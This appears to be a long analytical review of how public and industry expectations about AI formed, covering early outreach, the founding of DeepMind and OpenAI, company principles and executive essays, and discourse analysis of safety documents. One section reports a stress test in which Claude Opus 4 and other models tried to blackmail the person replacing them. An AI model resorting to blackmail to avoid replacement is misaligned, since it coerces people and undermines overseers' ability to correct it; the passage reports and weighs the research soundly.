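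The study also disputes an earlier account of who was to blame for the exaggeration. The historian Dianne Martin argued in 1993 that journalists misled the public about "awesome thinking machines" while computer scientists tried to correct them. Natale and Ballatore reply that leading AI researchers made the same claims in articles under their own names. Both accounts could be right, since Martin looked at newspapers and they looked at magazines for scientists and engineers. Their choice of magazines also makes the study better evidence of what AI researchers told other technical people than of what reached the general public.

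Ballatore and Natale's most interesting claim is that criticism helped keep the idea of a thinking machine alive by drawing attention to it. In a later chapter, they extend this to AI's failures, which they say gave each generation something new to argue about. This is plausible but hard to test, because if praise and criticism both strengthen a myth, almost any coverage supports the theory. A better test would compare AI with an equally ambitious technology that attracted less argument, to see whether public interest in that technology faded sooner.

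The main evidence for later decades is *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), by Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who had convened the 2009 panel on AI's long-term risks. They searched more than three million *New York Times* articles from January 1986 to June 2016 and paid online workers to rate the paragraphs that mentioned AI. Coverage rose sharply after 2009 and was more optimistic than pessimistic throughout the period. Worries about losing control of AI became more common towards the end.

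That timing fits the publicity around Bostrom, Hawking and Musk. But speech recognition and driverless cars were also improving in those years, and the study did not trace who had raised each worry. And despite its title, the study measured what one newspaper printed, which may differ from what the public believed.

Brennen, Howard and Nielsen analysed 760 articles about AI that six British news outlets published in the first eight months of 2018 for *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), a study for the Reuters Institute at Oxford. Nearly 60% were about industry products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the people and organisations that journalists used as sources came from industry, almost twice the share from universities and about six times the share from government. Almost 12% of the articles mentioned Elon Musk, though some of those may have been about his cars rather than his warnings.

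Developers therefore had reliable access to the British press by 2018. But the study covers a period after the early outreach, when large companies had AI products to sell and press offices to promote them. A small institute in California with a yearly conference had far less access. None of the three studies asked readers what they believed before and after reading, so the link between what people read and what they came to expect is an inference.

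### From the Summits to DeepMind and OpenAI

The early outreach had a much clearer effect on a few people who later started or financed AI companies. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, has said that he formed his expectations about AI in about 2001, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He came to think there was an even chance of human-level AI by 2028. He called his 2008 doctoral thesis *Machine Super Intelligence*, and the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch awarded him a $10,000 prize for his work.

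DeepMind's early investors included Thiel, whom Legg and Hassabis reached through the 2010 Summit, and Jaan Tallinn, who had helped build Skype. Tallinn read Yudkowsky's essays in 2009, arranged to meet him, and became a donor to the institute. Musk also invested, and said in 2014 that he wanted to keep an eye on AI more than to make a return.

OpenAI's links to the early outreach are mainly through Bostrom and Yudkowsky. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. That May he emailed Musk that he thought humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and suggested that someone other than Google should develop it first. The email became public years later through a legal dispute between them. In 2023 Altman wrote on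 Twitter that Yudkowsky had interested many people in the field in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding, and was "critical in the decision to start openai".

| Person | Contact with the early outreach | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | Read Kurzweil in about 2001; spoke at the 2010 Summit | Co-founded DeepMind |
| Peter Thiel | Co-founded the Summits in 2006 | Early investor in DeepMind |
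| Jaan Tallinn | Read Yudkowsky in 2009 | Early investor in DeepMind, later in Anthropic |
| Elon Musk | Recommended Bostrom's book in 2014 | Co-founded OpenAI |
| Sam Altman | Recommended Bostrom's book in 2015 | Co-founded OpenAI |

The 2015 email is the best of this evidence, because Altman wrote it privately, before OpenAI existed. His 2023 post deserves less weight because he was teasing Yudkowsky. He wrote that nobody had done more than Yudkowsky to speed up AI development, which Yudkowsky by then wanted to stop. Legg's account also deserves less weight, because he was recalling his reasons many years later.

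It is less certain that the companies owe their existence to the singularity community. Hassabis had been interested in machine intelligence since his youth as a chess player and games designer. Neural networks began to win image-recognition contests by wide margins in 2012, and Google and Facebook were soon hiring everyone they could find who knew how to train them. Somebody would have built large AI laboratories without the singularity community, but they might well have started later, and fewer of their leaders might have talked about superintelligence and extinction.

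DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. If the Summits and Yudkowsky's essays influenced these companies, they also indirectly affected hundreds of millions of people who had never heard of either. Documents and the accounts of the people involved support the links to founders and investors. The effect on public expectations is a reasonable inference. This history also bears out Bostrom's worry about attention hazards, since people who took the warnings seriously responded by building the technology.

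### What people expected before chatbots

The earliest good survey comes from 1963, when Robert Lee, a psychologist at IBM, studied the attitudes of about 3,000 Americans to computers. He found two separate beliefs, that computers were useful tools and that they were awesome thinking machines that might outdo people. Many people held both. The idea of a thinking machine was therefore already common seven years after Dartmouth, before most of the famous forecasts.

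Half a century later, Europeans' views of robots seem to have slowly become less positive. The EU's Eurobarometer found that 70% of people had a positive view of robots in 2012 and 64% in 2014. In 2017, when the question also mentioned AI, the figure was 61%.

The fullest American survey before chatbots dates from June 2018, when Zhang and Dafoe questioned 2,000 adults through the polling company YouGov for *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They found that 82% thought AI or robots needed careful management, much as Europeans did. Half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop AI, and 44% had that much confidence in technology companies.

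Each person also judged how likely five problems, chosen at random from a list of 13, were to affect large numbers of people within ten years. Americans thought violations of privacy, cyber attacks, surveillance and online manipulation the most likely. Zhang and Dafoe note that the media were covering these subjects heavily at the time, soon after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data. A critical AI failure that killed at least a tenth of humanity was among the problems people thought least likely.

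The low score for catastrophic failure suggests that singularity outreach did not strongly shape public opinion, but the question's ten-year limit weakens that evidence. Someone who had read Kurzweil and expected a disaster in the 2040s would correctly have given it a low rating. The question also described a scenario involving military systems and critical infrastructure, which differs from Bostrom's machine with the wrong goal.

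In *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), a longer report on the same survey, the median respondent saw a 54% chance that by 2028 machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical human. The 352 AI researchers whom Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2016 expected such machines much later, giving even odds of them within 45 years under a somewhat stricter definition. In the American survey, 12% expected the effect of such machines to be extremely bad, possibly extinction.

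The survey's designers chose 2028 as one of several dates to ask about, so its closeness to Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI by 2029 is a coincidence. People who have no idea also tend to answer near 50%. The survey does show that, more than four years before ChatGPT, many Americans thought very capable machines were quite possible within a decade, but it cannot show where they got the idea.

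### Science fiction and everyday experience

The public's expectations could instead have come from fiction. Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", ends with artificial workers wiping out nearly all of humanity. *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) and *The Terminator* (1984) reached larger audiences than any AI researcher could. The public's picture of AI also resembles fiction in some ways. When Stephen Cave and colleagues at Cambridge asked 1,078 British adults in 2018 to explain AI, a quarter described it as robots, although most AI then in use was software for tasks like search, translation and recommending films.

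Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found in a 2018 study that Americans who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. But people who already dislike such weapons may prefer those films, so the link does not prove that the films changed anyone's mind.

Fiction and outreach were never fully separate. Minsky and Good both advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001*, and Vinge wrote novels as well as lectures. A viewer who came to fear the film's computer, HAL, was partly responding to ideas from AI researchers, so that fear can't sensibly be credited to the film or the researchers alone. The fear of rebellious machines is older than AI research, so early outreach cannot have created it. But outreach could have made the fear more respectable, because professors were repeating it, or turned a vague fear into a forecast with a date.

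The other possibility is that people learn about computers mostly by using them. A clerk who corrects a payroll program's mistakes every day, for example, has reason to doubt that computers will soon take over the world. Martin's polls support this explanation. According to Natale and Ballatore, she found that belief in the awesome thinking machine weakened as computers entered workplaces in the early 1970s, although it survived for decades, mainly in its negative form.

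The 2018 American survey offers similar evidence. People with computer science or engineering degrees rated nearly every problem as less important than other people did. Younger people also rated the problems as less important. About 40% of Americans under 38 considered each problem very important, compared with 85% of those over 73. Familiarity may explain both gaps, but engineers also have careers that depend on new technology, and older people may be more cautious.

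Products can also raise expectations. People who tried Apple's Siri in 2011 had a phone that could talk with them, but they regularly saw how little it understood. ChatGPT was much better at conversation. If using products shapes expectations this much, any early forecast probably had a small effect compared with the products that followed.

### What would isolate the effect

The outreach's influence on founders and funders is the only effect with much direct evidence. To measure its effect on the wider public, researchers would ideally have asked people the same questions before and after they encountered it, and compared them with similar people who did not. Nobody did this in 1970 or 2006, and a national poll would have been a poor substitute because so few people encountered the outreach. If 2% of adults read about a Singularity Summit and their expectations shifted by 10 points, two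 polls of close to a million people each would be needed for a good chance of detecting the change.

An experiment today could not measure how a chapter of Kurzweil affected a reader in 2005 who had never spoken to a convincing machine. Researchers could give volunteers the same chapter, but most of the volunteers would already have used a chatbot.

Historians might still find natural experiments. *Life* printed its article on Shakey in November 1970. If a poll from that winter recorded which magazines people read, historians could compare *Life* readers with readers of similar magazines. The comparison would be stronger if the poll had asked about computers both before and after the article. The BBC's 1973 debate could be studied the same way if any survey recorded who watched it. Either study would also need data on which films people had seen and whether they used a computer at work, since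 these could produce the same beliefs.

Dated documents would be more useful than further interviews for studying founders. Diaries, emails and funding pitches from before 2010 could show whether people like Legg and Hassabis had planned an AI company before they met the singularity community. Researchers could also compare these founders with other young scientists who had the same training but never attended a Singularity Summit.

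## How have AI companies addressed the public since 2015?

OpenAI introduced itself in a short blog post in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with $1 billion in pledged donations and no need to earn a return (OpenAI, 2015). Its researchers would publish their work, and it would share any patents with the world. The founders thought it was hard to predict when human-level AI would arrive, and they found its potential benefit and harm to society equally hard to imagine. They asked nothing of the general public, though they clearly hoped to attract researchers.

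The word "safely" has since been removed from one sentence in the post. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, copied the post the same day for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. In that copy, the founders want AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". On OpenAI's website, the sentence now ends at "possible". The original wording was clumsy, so someone may have removed the word only to tidy the sentence.

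### OpenAI's Charter

OpenAI became less committed to openness within a few years. In its filings for 2016 and 2017, which Fortune (2026) reviewed, it said it wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". In its 2018 Charter, it said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce what it published.

The Charter's most unusual promise was that OpenAI would stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project was "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" and came close to building AGI first. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. But OpenAI would itself judge the rival's values and chances, so outsiders would have found it hard to show that it had broken the promise.

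In 2023, in a post about its plans for AGI, OpenAI cited its 2018 promise to stop competing in certain situations, along with a cap on its investors' returns, as a sign that its incentives favoured a good outcome. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. Altman (2026) did not include the promise in the five principles he set out in *Our principles* that April. He wrote that OpenAI would sometimes have to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. This statement covers more situations than the promise but doesn't commit OpenAI to stop competing. Altman also said that OpenAI would be transparent about when, how and why its principles changed, but he did not say whether the promise still held.

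### Google's list of things it would not build

Google published its AI principles after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a programme to help the US military analyse drone footage. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reported that thousands of employees signed a petition against the work in April 2018 and dozens resigned the next month.

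That June, Google announced seven principles, including avoiding unfair bias, protecting privacy and testing for safety. It called them "concrete standards" that would govern its research and products. It also named four kinds of AI that it would not build:

- technology likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and other technology mainly meant to injure people or directly help to do so
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
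- technology whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights

Most of these were AI ethics concerns, and Google did not mention superintelligence. Google said it would still build a risky technology if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, and that it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training. It is debatable whether Google's list would have ruled out software that picks out objects in drone footage.

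Google replaced the principles in February 2025. In Google's *Responsible AI*, James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis announced three broad "tenets": bold innovation, responsible development and collaboration. They pointed to a global competition for AI leadership and wrote that democracies should lead it. They did not mention that Google had removed its list of excluded applications. Bloomberg discovered the removal by comparing the web page with earlier screenshots, and The Boston Globe ran its report as *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*. Google still promised to follow widely accepted principles of international law and to weigh benefits against risks, but its principles no longer ruled out any type of product. A year later Google (2026) described the change as an update to reflect its "latest understanding" of AI's opportunities and risks.

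### GPT-2 and "too dangerous to release"

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, and withheld the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed possible misuses, including misleading news articles, impersonation and spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right. It wrote that other researchers could build something similar, but that the delay would give the field time to discuss the consequences.

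OpenAI then released the model in stages. The first public version was 8% of the size of the full one, according to MIT Technology Review, and larger versions followed in May and August. The full model came out in November. By then OpenAI had some evidence about the risks:

- Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, the next largest 6.72 and the medium one 6.07. OpenAI took the small last step as a reason to release the full model.
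- Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train GPT-2 to produce propaganda for their cause.
- OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

The lack of known misuse does not show whether the delay was sensible, because GPT-2 may have been harmless or people who wanted to misuse it may have been hard to detect. Altman now takes the first view. In his 2026 principles, he called the concern about GPT-2 "misplaced" but credited it with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", its policy of releasing models step by step so that society can adapt.

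OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 said the company was withholding the model because of "concerns about malicious applications". It did not use the phrase most people associate with GPT-2, "too dangerous to release". The Gradient's *OpenAI*, a contemporary criticism of the decision, described a flurry of media coverage about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release". Seven years later, The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* presented the phrase as a quotation from OpenAI, which made a cautious statement about an experiment look like a boast about the model's power.

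The Decoder compared GPT-2 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026 to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark had helped write the GPT-2 announcement before they co-founded Anthropic. But Anthropic had much stronger evidence of danger than OpenAI had for GPT-2. It said that Mythos had found thousands of serious software flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The developer Simon Willison said that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to "build buzz", but he expected that the caution was justified this time.

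### The extinction statement of 2023

ChatGPT made AI companies famous at the end of 2022, and their leaders were soon talking about extinction to a much larger audience. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war.

The Future of Life Institute, in a review of how companies talk about extreme risks, lists who signed from each of them:

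- **Anthropic:** Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah, all co-founders
- **Google DeepMind:** Hassabis, Shane Legg and Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer
- **OpenAI:** Altman, his co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and the board member Adam D'Angelo
- **xAI:** the co-founders Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, but not Elon Musk

Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed as well, as did Bill Gates. The institute lists nobody from Meta.

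The statement attracted these signatories partly because it was short. It gave no probability or date, did not explain how AI might kill everyone, and called for no particular policy, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both sign it. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had asked AI labs to pause the training of the most powerful systems for six months. Musk signed that letter, but the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not. The 2023 statement is therefore good evidence that these leaders were willing to call extinction a serious risk in public, but little evidence of what they were prepared to give up to reduce it.

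Some of them were more specific elsewhere. That May, Altman told a Senate committee that the government should license powerful models and require outside audits. Amodei told senators in July that AI might help people make biological weapons within two or three years.

### Five essays about the future

Since 2024 several executives have also published long personal essays. Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024 to correct the impression that he was a pessimist. He described "powerful AI", a term he prefers to AGI, as something like a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, work on its own for days or weeks, and run as millions of copies.

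His best-known prediction is that such AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. He reasons as follows:

1. A few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Many are tools, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR.
2. A small number of scientists make most of these discoveries, often years after they first became possible. This suggests that talent is in short supply.
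3. Millions of capable AI researchers could therefore make such discoveries at least ten times as fast.
4. A hundredfold increase is less likely, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

Amodei acknowledges that the tenfold figure is a guess, and his prediction depends on it. If the rate only tripled, ten years would bring 30 years of progress. He expects clinical trials to slow progress less than critics think, because trials take longest when a drug barely works. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in about nine months. He also rejects the idea that superintelligence would transform the world within days, which he calls "the Singularity", because even a country of geniuses would have to wait for cells to grow.

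Altman's "The Gentle Singularity", from June 2025, is shorter and calmer. He wrote that the take-off had already begun, that 2026 would probably bring systems capable of new insights, and that robots that do useful work in the real world might follow in 2027. He expected whole classes of jobs to disappear, but he also expected the world to get richer fast enough to consider policies that were unthinkable before. He wanted developers to first solve the alignment problem of making AI reliably pursue what people want over the long term, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available.

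Mark Zuckerberg's "Personal Superintelligence", published that July, says the least about danger. Meta's chief executive said that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that everyone should have their own, to help them pursue their goals, create things and be better friends. He expected people to use it through devices such as smart glasses, which Meta sells. He contrasted this with unnamed rivals who wanted to automate all valuable work and leave people living on handouts. The rivals' goal sounds close to OpenAI's definition of AGI, although Altman also says that individuals should hold the power that AI brings. Zuckerberg spent about two sentences on safety, promising to be rigorous about new risks and careful about which models Meta made public.

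In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who now runs Microsoft's AI division, called for "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced systems that serve people, work on particular problems and have limits on their autonomy. He rejected a race to AGI and gave medicine, clean energy and personal companions as examples of what to work on instead. In August he had argued that companies should not design AI to seem conscious. However, a system able to find new treatments may need a good deal of autonomy, and a company that restricts its systems may lose customers to one that does not.

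Amodei returned to the risks in January 2026 with *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), which begins with rules for discussing them. He says writers should avoid "doomerism", by which he means both believing that disaster is inevitable and treating AI risk in a quasi-religious way. They should also admit uncertainty, and governments should intervene as little as the problem allows. He blames sensational voices in 2023 and 2024 for a political backlash, and thinks real danger is considerably closer in 2026 than it was then.

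| Essay | Main promise | Main dangers named | Timing | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024) | Decades of medical progress in 5 to 10 years | Mostly left aside | Powerful AI possible by 2026 | Democracies keep the lead in AI |
| Altman, "The Gentle Singularity" (2025) | Abundant intelligence and energy | Misaligned AI, concentrated power, lost jobs | New insights in 2026, useful robots in 2027 | Solve alignment, then spread access |
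| Zuckerberg, "Personal Superintelligence" (2025) | An AI that helps each person pursue their own goals | "Novel safety concerns", central control | Rest of the decade decisive | Give it to individuals |
| Suleyman, "Towards Humanist Superintelligence" (2025) | Better medicine, clean energy | Autonomous systems beyond human control | No date for superintelligence | Limit AI's autonomy |
| Amodei, "The Adolescence of Technology" (2026) | Mostly left to the 2024 essay | Loss of control, biological weapons, lost jobs, concentrated power | Powerful AI possible in 1 to 2 years | Disclosure laws, chip export controls, taxes, philanthropy |

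Amodei's forecast for powerful AI has moved later. In October 2024 he thought it might arrive as early as 2026. Fifteen months later he said it could be one to two years away, which meant 2027 or early 2028. AI had improved greatly by then, so this is a much smaller slip than those of the 1960s. He also hedged both times, adding in 2026 that powerful AI could be "considerably further out". Kahn (2026) left out the hedge in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, telling Fortune's readers that Amodei expected human-level AI within two years.

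Kahn found the remedies more newsworthy than the warnings. Amodei called for progressive taxation, possibly aimed at AI companies' profits, and told billionaires that if they opposed a good version they would get "a bad version designed by a mob". He wanted companies to reassign workers instead of dismissing them, and said that Anthropic's co-founders had all promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Amodei also often cited the written "constitution" that guides Claude, Anthropic's model, as a protection against various dangers, as Kahn noticed, so a reader could take the essay as both a warning and an advertisement.

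### Who warns, and who does not

The companies have never agreed about whether AI could cause human extinction. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the idea "complete B.S." in 2024 and said researchers should first have some hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. Nick Clegg, who ran Meta's global affairs, compared the debate to a moral panic. Mark Zuckerberg worried more about a hostile government or an untrustworthy company controlling powerful AI. Outside the companies that build the leading models, Nvidia's Jensen Huang told *The New Yorker* in 2023 that AI was "no different than how microwaves work".

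Leaders of the same company disagree too. The Future of Life Institute found that Hassabis and Legg regularly discuss extreme risks in interviews, but Google's leadership does not. At a Paris summit in February 2025, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the biggest risk could be missing out. Amodei called the same summit a "missed opportunity" because it had paid too little attention to the dangers. At xAI, Musk has put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10% to 20%, but the institute found that the company does not publish information about extreme risks.

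DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap models startled investors in January 2025, is much quieter. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, rarely speaks in public. Reuters reported that the Chinese government had told the company not to talk to the media without approval, so his silence is weak evidence of what he believes. One DeepSeek researcher, Chen Deli, spoke at a state-backed conference in November 2025. He was optimistic about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society. He expected machines eventually to free people from all work, which he said would shake society "to its core".

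Despite political control over Chinese companies, Peng Zhang, the chief executive of Z.ai, signed a Future of Life Institute statement in October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. This is far more demanding than the statement Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed in 2023. Alibaba's leaders, by contrast, seldom discuss the subject.

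The institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI, and its review relies on quotations that its staff found, mostly in English. The review may therefore omit some remarks, especially by Chinese executives. Still, most of the quotations are public and easy to check. A newspaper reader in 2025 would have read very different accounts of the same technology from different executives.

### Products, jobs and share sales

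Altman's public tone softened as OpenAI grew from a laboratory into a consumer business. In 2015 he said that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world". In early 2023, soon after ChatGPT's launch, he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". That November he told an interviewer that he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and his 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" did not mention extinction. His policy requests changed too. In 2023 he asked senators for licensing, but in May 2025 he told them that requiring government approval for AI would be "disastrous" for American leadership.

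OpenAI has sounded more worried than its chief executive, Sam Altman, has in his essays. In November 2025, five months after Altman's "The Gentle Singularity", the company called the risks of superintelligent systems "potentially catastrophic" and said that safety research could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down.

Amodei's emphasis has shifted from the danger of biological weapons in 2023 to medical progress in 2024 and back to danger in 2026, but his policy requests have grown steadily stronger. Semafor reported that in June 2025 he opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws and asked for a national rule requiring leading companies to disclose their safety policies. In January 2026 he still wanted limited rules while evidence accumulated. In a new essay that June, he wrote that measures such as transparency laws and export controls were "not enough". According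 to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he now thought the government should be able to block dangerous models. He also asked for faster approval of drugs discovered with AI and a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons.

From 2025, executives warned more about jobs. In May 2025, Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, and in January 2026 he gave a range of one to five years. People can check such a forecast against what happens at their own workplaces, unlike a warning about extinction. Amodei's record on similar questions is mixed. Early in 2025, he predicted that AI would write up to 90% of software code within months. A year later, Kahn reported that this was largely true at Anthropic, but that AI wrote 20% to 40% of the code at most other businesses.

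By 2026 some people in the industry thought the warnings had gone too far. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, complained that the companies' leaders were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public". Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* reported that several chief executives had said in private that they feared a movement to ban AI before the 2028 election. They could not agree on a more hopeful message, partly because the most impressive new products were coding tools and agents that looked likely to take people's jobs.

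Altman offered one such message in the principles he published that April. He wrote of universal prosperity and presented OpenAI's enormous spending on computers, which he admitted looked "weird" beside its revenue, as a way to make AI cheap enough for everyone. OpenAI, which in 2015 had called itself "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", now had to explain to investors and the public why it was spending so far ahead of its income.

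US law restricts how a company may promote itself shortly before it sells shares to the public, which gives executives a reason to say less. Anthropic was approaching such a sale in 2026, but Amodei still published his strongest demands for regulation that June.

### How a blackmail test reached television

In May 2025 Anthropic reported in the system card for its new model, Claude Opus 4, that in an invented workplace scenario the model often tried to blackmail the person responsible for replacing it. Anthropic's researchers had designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid replacement. A month later they reported that models from several other companies also attempted blackmail in similar tests, and that they knew of no such case in real use.

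The CBS programme *60 Minutes* described the test that November in a segment about Anthropic. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who runs an online teaching company, called the coverage highly misleading in *Why People Don’t Trust AI and What To Do About It*, citing an article by Nirit Weiss-Blatt. He wrote that skilled researchers had worked hard to corner the model into blackmail, but that news reports had led many people to think it did this naturally and had given them a wildly exaggerated idea of how often AI schemes against people.

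Ng is right about what the test can measure. If a model resorts to blackmail in 80 of 100 runs of a scenario built to provoke it, the result shows that the model is capable of blackmail and that its training has not reliably prevented it. The result does not show how often the model would blackmail someone in ordinary office work, where the rate could be zero, just as a crash test does not show how often a car's owner will crash.

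Ng's criticism of the broadcast is less convincing. *60 Minutes* told viewers that the blackmail happened in an extreme stress test set at a fictional company, and that Claude no longer attempted it after Anthropic made changes. Some viewers probably remembered the blackmail and forgot the rest, but Ng offered no survey of what they understood. Models from different companies also behaved the same way, which makes it harder to dismiss the result as a trick that worked on one system.

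Ng blamed the companies as well as the journalists. He wrote that leading developers had exaggerated AI's dangers to make their technology seem extraordinarily powerful, for example by comparing it to nuclear weapons. He said the field had to stop "self-inflicting these wounds". Amodei disagreed in his June 2026 essay. According to The Decoder, he rejected the claim that the industry merely had a public-relations problem and wrote that the public's concern was justified.

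## What picture of safety and the future do company texts present?

Ng and Amodei were arguing about a handful of famous statements. AI companies publish far more than that, and several scholars have systematically read hundreds of their documents to see how the companies describe safety and the future.

### How discourse analysis works

Discourse analysis is the study of how people use language to present a subject. Gill, in *Discourse Analysis in Media and Communications Research*, describes it as a family of approaches rather than a single method. Discourse analysts all doubt that language simply records facts. For example, a hospital that calls its patients "customers" may treat the same illnesses as any other, but the word suggests a different relationship. Critical discourse analysts also ask who gains power from a way of speaking, so they usually start out suspicious.

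A typical study has five steps:

1. The researcher chooses a set of documents, called a corpus, by a rule that others could repeat, such as every post a company tagged "safety" in 2024.
2. She reads some of them and drafts codes, which are short labels for passages, such as "names a risk" or "asks users to help".
3. A second person codes the same passages separately. They compare results and rewrite any code that they applied differently.
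4. They code the remaining documents.
5. They look for patterns, including things the documents leave out, and interpret them.

Agreement between coders is a useful check, but chance can inflate it. If two people each applied a code to a random tenth of the passages, they would still agree on 82% of them, mostly because neither had applied it. Researchers often correct for this. Even perfect agreement shows only that the labels are clear. To test the interpretation, researchers have to look for passages that contradict it, try other explanations, and compare the corpus with documents by a different kind of author.

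### One sentence from OpenAI's Charter

OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) quote this sentence as an example of how companies take on responsibility.

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to put someone else's interests first. A trustee who manages a child's inheritance has one, and a court can make the trustee pay for breaching it. OpenAI's use of the term makes its commitment sound as serious, but humanity never appointed OpenAI and can't sue it. The word "primary" implies that OpenAI has other duties, which the sentence doesn't name. A critical analyst might code the sentence as "claims responsibility" and "names no enforcer", and conclude that OpenAI was claiming a guardian's authority without the legal liability.

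The sentence can also be read more innocently, as a rather grand description of the law and a useful warning to anyone who hoped to profit from OpenAI. OpenAI was a non-profit in 2018, and the directors of an American charity have a legal duty, enforceable by a state attorney general, to pursue its stated purpose.

The rest of the Charter slightly favours the critical reading, since it let OpenAI decide when its promise to stop competing applied. Neither reading shows whether the people who wrote the sentence meant it.

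### Seventy-five safety documents

De and her colleagues presented their study at CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers. They chose OpenAI, Google and Anthropic because market data showed their chatbots were widely used. They left out Microsoft because most of its documents addressed other businesses.

They searched each company's website through Google for any of seven words: harm, responsibility, trust, safety, transparency, accountability and mitigation. They then checked the top 25 results for relevance. The final corpus, collected by July 2025, had 75 documents: 38 updates on matters such as new policies and committees, 28 opinion pieces and 9 help or research pages.

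The corpus is a reasonable sample of what a curious member of the public might find. But the documents, including Google's own, came from Google's search engine. The corpus also mixes the 2018 Charter with posts from years later, so it can't show how the companies' language changed.

Two of the researchers developed the codes together and tested them on random batches of documents. One then coded the whole corpus. The researchers published the documents and the codebook so others can check their work, but they did not report how often the two coders agreed.

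**Responsibility and accountability.** All three companies accepted responsibility in general terms and pointed to precautions such as testing models before release. They also assigned some responsibility to others. Google asked for "concrete, context-specific guidance from governments and civil society" and worried that users might trust a system more than they should. Anthropic wrote, "We know we can't do this work alone".

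De and colleagues distinguish this from accountability, the obligation to explain and justify harm that has happened. They found the documents vague on accountability. Google, for instance, promised to help shape accountability and regulation but did not say who would face consequences when its AI hurt someone.

The quotations support this finding, but a comparison with other industries would make it more informative. Carmakers' safety pages also rarely explain who pays after a crash, because courts decide that. The corpus also includes a transparency report that OpenAI published under the European Union's Digital Services Act, so the companies are accountable to outsiders for some things.

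**Governance.** The companies described their own committees and policies at length. One was OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which initially included its chief executive, Sam Altman. The companies also supported limited regulation. Anthropic wanted rules to be "as surgical as possible". Google advised governments to be cautious about changing liability law. It wrote that self-regulation and co-regulation, in which companies and governments share the work, were best in "the vast majority of instances".

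De and colleagues conclude that the companies used the language of collaboration while trying to limit outside control. This fits Google's advice on liability well, but it fits Anthropic less well, because Anthropic asked for "surgical" rules and, in the same document, urged governments to act promptly. Google also wrote that it would be "undemocratic" for companies alone to set the standards for some transformative uses. De and colleagues treat this as a way for Google to strengthen its authority over everything else. If both resisting regulation and asking for it count as attempts to gain authority, no statement about regulation could count against their theory.

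The documents covered risks ranging from biased answers to biological weapons and AI that deliberately evades its safeguards. The companies presented safety as a continuous cycle of testing, monitoring and correction. OpenAI justified releasing its models gradually by writing that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". This is true, but it also serves the interests of a company that wants to release a model with some problems unsolved.

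Anthropic compared AI testing to radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations and test flights for new aircraft. De and colleagues argue that such comparisons make the companies' authority seem legitimate. But nuclear plants and airliners need approval from outside regulators, so a reader could just as easily conclude that AI companies should need it too.

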